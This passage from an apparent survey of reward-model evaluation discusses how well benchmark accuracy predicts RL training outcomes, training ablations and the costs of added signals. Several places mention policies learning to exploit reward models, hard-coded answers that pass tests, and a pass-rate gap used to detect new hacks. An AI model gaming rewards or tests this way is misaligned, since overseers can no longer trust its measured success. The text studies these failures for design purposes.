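They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models, and the relationship largely disappeared. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 percent on the benchmark did about equally well. Reward models that were descended from a different model than the policy, or trained on different prompts, did much worse, including some with top benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint for each reward model, so a reward model that the policy later learned to exploit could still look good.

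Choosing among finished answers depends only on which answer scores highest, whereas training uses every score. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that estimate whether a coding agent's attempt to fix a bug succeeded. Using them to select among attempts improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 percent, but training improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other. The model that worked in training had an AUROC 0.095 higher and was about three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual success rates.

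Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some do no harm. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, the gradient pushes an output up in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and all others have a reward of −1. The gradient then pushes the mediocre output up about 18 times as strongly as the best one. The policy can concentrate on the mediocre output and stop improving for a long time, so a reward model that wrongly gives that output a low score can speed up learning.

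Shang and colleagues therefore propose a measure that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average reward, because training rarely makes such answers more likely. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of the true reward, so that model's biases affect these figures.

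A judge model can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with nearly equal scores on RewardBench 2, 87.9 and 88.5 percent. Training with the first improved the policy, while training with the second, RRM-32B, eventually damaged it. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 36.7 percent of its correct choices, compared with 20.1 percent for the first judge. Across the judges used for training, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with the policies' average performance. The correlation rose to 0.92 when a choice counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound.

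These correlations come from a handful of judges, including the researchers' own, and RRM-32B strongly affects them. For the six other judges whose results the paper lists, the correlations calculated here are 0.66 for accuracy and 0.81 for accuracy with sound reasons. Checking the reasons still helps, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

Results from robotics are more favourable to offline tests. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward's offline accuracy and the results of training on it in three simulated tasks. It measured accuracy by the average size of the errors, which may suit training better than a ranking does. But *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots, reports that researchers rarely publish both a checker's accuracy and the results of training with it. It also reports that the two diverge most when the checker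 supplies the training reward.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which evaluates whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with the performance of trained policies than other benchmarks' scores do. Even a benchmark that predicted training results well would not answer Holmström's question. It scores each reward model by itself, so its scores, like the reviewer's raw approval rates, do not show what information the reward model adds to the tests.

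### Training with and without the signal

A training ablation directly measures the effect of adding the signal. The designer trains the same starting policy twice on the same prompts, once with the signal in the reward and once without, and compares the resulting policies using labels that neither reward contains. Because random rewards have improved some models, it is also useful to add a control run in which the reviewer's verdicts are shuffled among patches for the same bug with the same test result. Shuffling keeps the approval rates but removes the evidence about care, so any gain that remains in the control run does not come from that evidence.

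Shum and colleagues ran an ablation of this kind, without the shuffled control. Their combined reward starts at 1 if the patch passes the tests, 0 if it fails and −0.5 if the agent does not finish, then adds a reward model's score between 0 and 1. The policy trained on this reward solved 54.8 percent of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent for the policy trained on tests alone. That difference is only about one standard error if the two results are independent. The combined reward also did best on all four of the other benchmarks they tried, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

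The reward model learned from attempts labelled by test results, so it may have added little evidence of quality beyond what good tests would provide. It could still help by ranking attempts that the tests score equally, or by smoothing over errors in individual tests. An ablation shows whether a signal helps but not why, and the reason affects whether the benefit will last.

The reason for an improvement is even harder to find when several things change at once. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates mobile phones, whose success rate rose from 72.52 to 77.42 percent after its developers rebuilt the judge. They attribute the gain to measuring the same objective more accurately. They judged each attempt five times to average out randomness, but they also began to require every condition for success, where any one of several had been enough before. So the gain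 may come from fewer false acceptances as well as from less noise.

*SeekJudge* (2026) isolates one change more cleanly, in training an agent to use presentation software. With a judge calibrated offline, without any attempts from the policy being trained, the agent reached a test success rate of 36.52 percent, 6.1 points higher than with a rule-based reward. Recalibrating the judge on attempts from the training environments raised the rate to 38.84 percent, so offline calibration gave most of the gain in this setting.

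### From findings to uses

The results of these tests suggest whether and how to use a signal. The guide below matches test results to uses by applying the earlier sections, and no experiment has tested it.

| Finding | Use |
|---|---|
| Separates good from bad attempts given the other signals, and still does after training | Weighted term |
| Identifies unacceptable attempts and almost never rejects good ones | Gate |
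| Equally common for every behaviour, but explains luck in another signal | Baseline |
| Informative now, but loses its information when rewarded | Held-out signal |
| Adds nothing given the other signals | None, unless the designer values it for itself |

Reviewer approval would make a poor gate, because requiring it would discard 120 of the 400 careful patches that pass the tests. The scan for hard-coded answers would make a much better gate, because it wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest patches. The log of machine breakdowns belongs in the baseline, because breakdowns explain some failures but are unrelated to care.

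The choice between a gate and a weighted term also depends on what the policy can already do. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When it initially followed one far more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When it initially followed each about equally often, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked, so the designer may need to try both.

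### Costs outside the theorem

Holmström's theorem assumes that a signal takes no resources to use once it exists. If an engineer needs half an hour to judge a patch properly, 1,000 labels take 500 hours, and repeating the test on a trained policy takes another 500. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues also count the resources needed to train a reward model, run it on every output and maintain it. Judges that write out their reasons tend to be slower. Liu and colleagues suggest that a checker that needs few resources could handle most cases and pass the rest to a more demanding one.

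Each additional candidate signal doubles the number of possible rewards, so five candidates can form 32 even before the designer chooses any weights. Trying many candidates on the same labelled attempts also makes it likely that a useless one will pass by chance. A designer who tests 20 useless signals at the usual 5 percent level should expect one to look informative, so the final choice needs new data.

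Every added signal also gives the policy something else to exploit, and a test can cover only the hacks that the designer has thought of. SeekJudge tracks one warning sign during training, the gap between the rise in the judge's pass rate and the rise under rule-based checks on the same attempts. If the judge's rate rises by 20 points and the rule-based rate by only 5, the other 15 points may be real improvement that the rules miss or a new hack, and someone has to read the attempts to find out which.
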